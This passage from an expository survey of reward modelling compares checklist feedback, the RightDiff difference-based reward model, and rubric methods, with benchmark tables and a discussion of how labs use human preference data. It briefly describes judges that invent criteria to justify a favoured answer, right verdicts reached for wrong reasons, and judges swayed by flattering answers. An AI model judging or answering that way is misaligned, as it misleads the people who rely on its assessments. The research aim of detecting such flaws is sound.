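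In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues use a language model to turn each instruction into a checklist. The answers' checklist scores determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected. The method, RLCF, then uses ordinary DPO, so it replaces the rater and the criteria for judging but still trains on pairs.

### RightDiff: criteria from the differences between two answers

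A rubric written from the prompt alone may miss what separates two particular answers. If both give the right season, a criterion about the season can't decide between them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a generative reward model to start with the differences:

1. It lists how the two answers differ, quoting both, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
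2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It judges the answers on each criterion, allowing ties.
4. It weighs these results and picks a winner.

A model that sees both answers may invent criteria to justify the one it already favors. To discourage this, the researchers had a much larger model write the training examples and hid the answers from it during the second step, so it had to work from the list of differences. They kept only the examples whose verdict matched the existing preference label.

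In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward was

reward = (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0) × (total match with the reference reasons / number of reference reasons)

Suppose the reference lists two reasons: the long garlic answer has the wrong season, and the short one leaves out the planting depth. If the reward model's output lists the wrong season and then the long answer's friendliness, it matches one of the two reasons. The score is 0.5 if the model picks the labelled winner and 0 if it picks the other answer. Only the model's first two reasons count, so listing more wouldn't raise the score.

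Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, starting from the same fine-tuned model, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%. The full method reached 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. Training on verdicts alone also raised the share of verdicts that were correct but lacked the right reasons from 11.5% to 21.6%, while the full method cut it to 5.1%.

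Chen and colleagues then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs chosen by different methods. Their comparison is one of the more useful recent ones because it puts ordinary reward models, checklists and rubrics in one table. The scores are win rates from AI judges, and the last column corrects for length.

| How the pairs were chosen | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected |
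|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Ratings from an AI judge | 51.0% | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Checklists (RLCF) | 54.6% | 36.2% | 37.1% |
| ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model | 50.8% | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| Skywork's earlier reward model | 55.1% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| RubricRM, a rubric-based reward model | 52.9% | 47.0% | 41.3% |
| RightDiff, 8 billion parameters | 56.4% | 47.1% | 42.5% |

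Checklists clearly beat a plain AI rating, but they beat only one of the two ordinary reward models on Arena-Hard and neither on AlpacaEval. RightDiff did best on every measure, but its lead over Skywork's earlier reward model was only 1.3 points on Arena-Hard and 1.0 on AlpacaEval after correcting for length. Nvidia's Arena-Hard scores for HelpSteer3 had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so leads of this size could be due to chance.

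RightDiff's claim to surpass all open reward models doesn't hold, because its results leave out Skywork-Reward-V2. The Skywork version built on Qwen3-8B, the same base model RightDiff used, scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench. However, Liu and colleagues trained it on 26 million pairs, while RightDiff learned from about 55,000. The gap in scores is therefore not evidence against criteria as such, but it does show how well plain comparisons can work with enough carefully selected data.

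### Whose judgement the new methods learn

Where a program can reliably check the result, a developer has little reason to ask raters which of two solutions looks better. For open-ended work, the claim that rubrics have beaten comparisons is weaker than it looks from the benchmark tables, because some rubric methods still learn from comparisons. RightDiff had to agree with a preference label to earn any reward, and some of those labels were human choices from HelpSteer3. The methods that learn criteria from human critiques also rely on comparisons.

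The tests have a similar limitation because they also measure agreement with preference labels or with an AI judge's comparisons. None of the rubric or checklist results above comes from people judging the tuned assistants or from experts checking their answers.

AI judges have better support, because people judged the assistants in both the Anthropic and Google experiments. The Google result is cleaner because PaLM 2 had learned to follow instructions but hadn't been through reinforcement learning, so its judgements didn't simply repeat what an earlier reward model had learned from raters. At Anthropic, the assistant that criticized and rewrote its own answers had already learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, as had the feedback model in the version that reasoned before choosing.

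But people in both experiments again judged answers by reading them, so an AI judge that shares raters' weakness for confident or flattering answers would look as good as one that doesn't. A stronger test would give one developer rubrics and another new human comparisons at the same cost, then have specialists check the resulting assistants' answers for mistakes.

### What the laboratories disclose

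Lambert wrote in 2026 that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preference data in their latest models. Liu, Shi and Sun report that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality, but this could mean either that people label the training pairs or that they only check an AI judge's work. Chalkidis found that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't settle the question either.

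Users' choices are equally hard to trace. A company that asks users which of two answers is better may train on their votes or use them only to evaluate its models.

According to Lambert, the other main uses of spending on human work are writing prompts, which determine what a model practises on, and creating tasks that are still difficult for the best models. Many newer teams collect no human preference data and rely on AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. If that reward model was trained on people's choices, the team is still using human comparisons that somebody else paid for.
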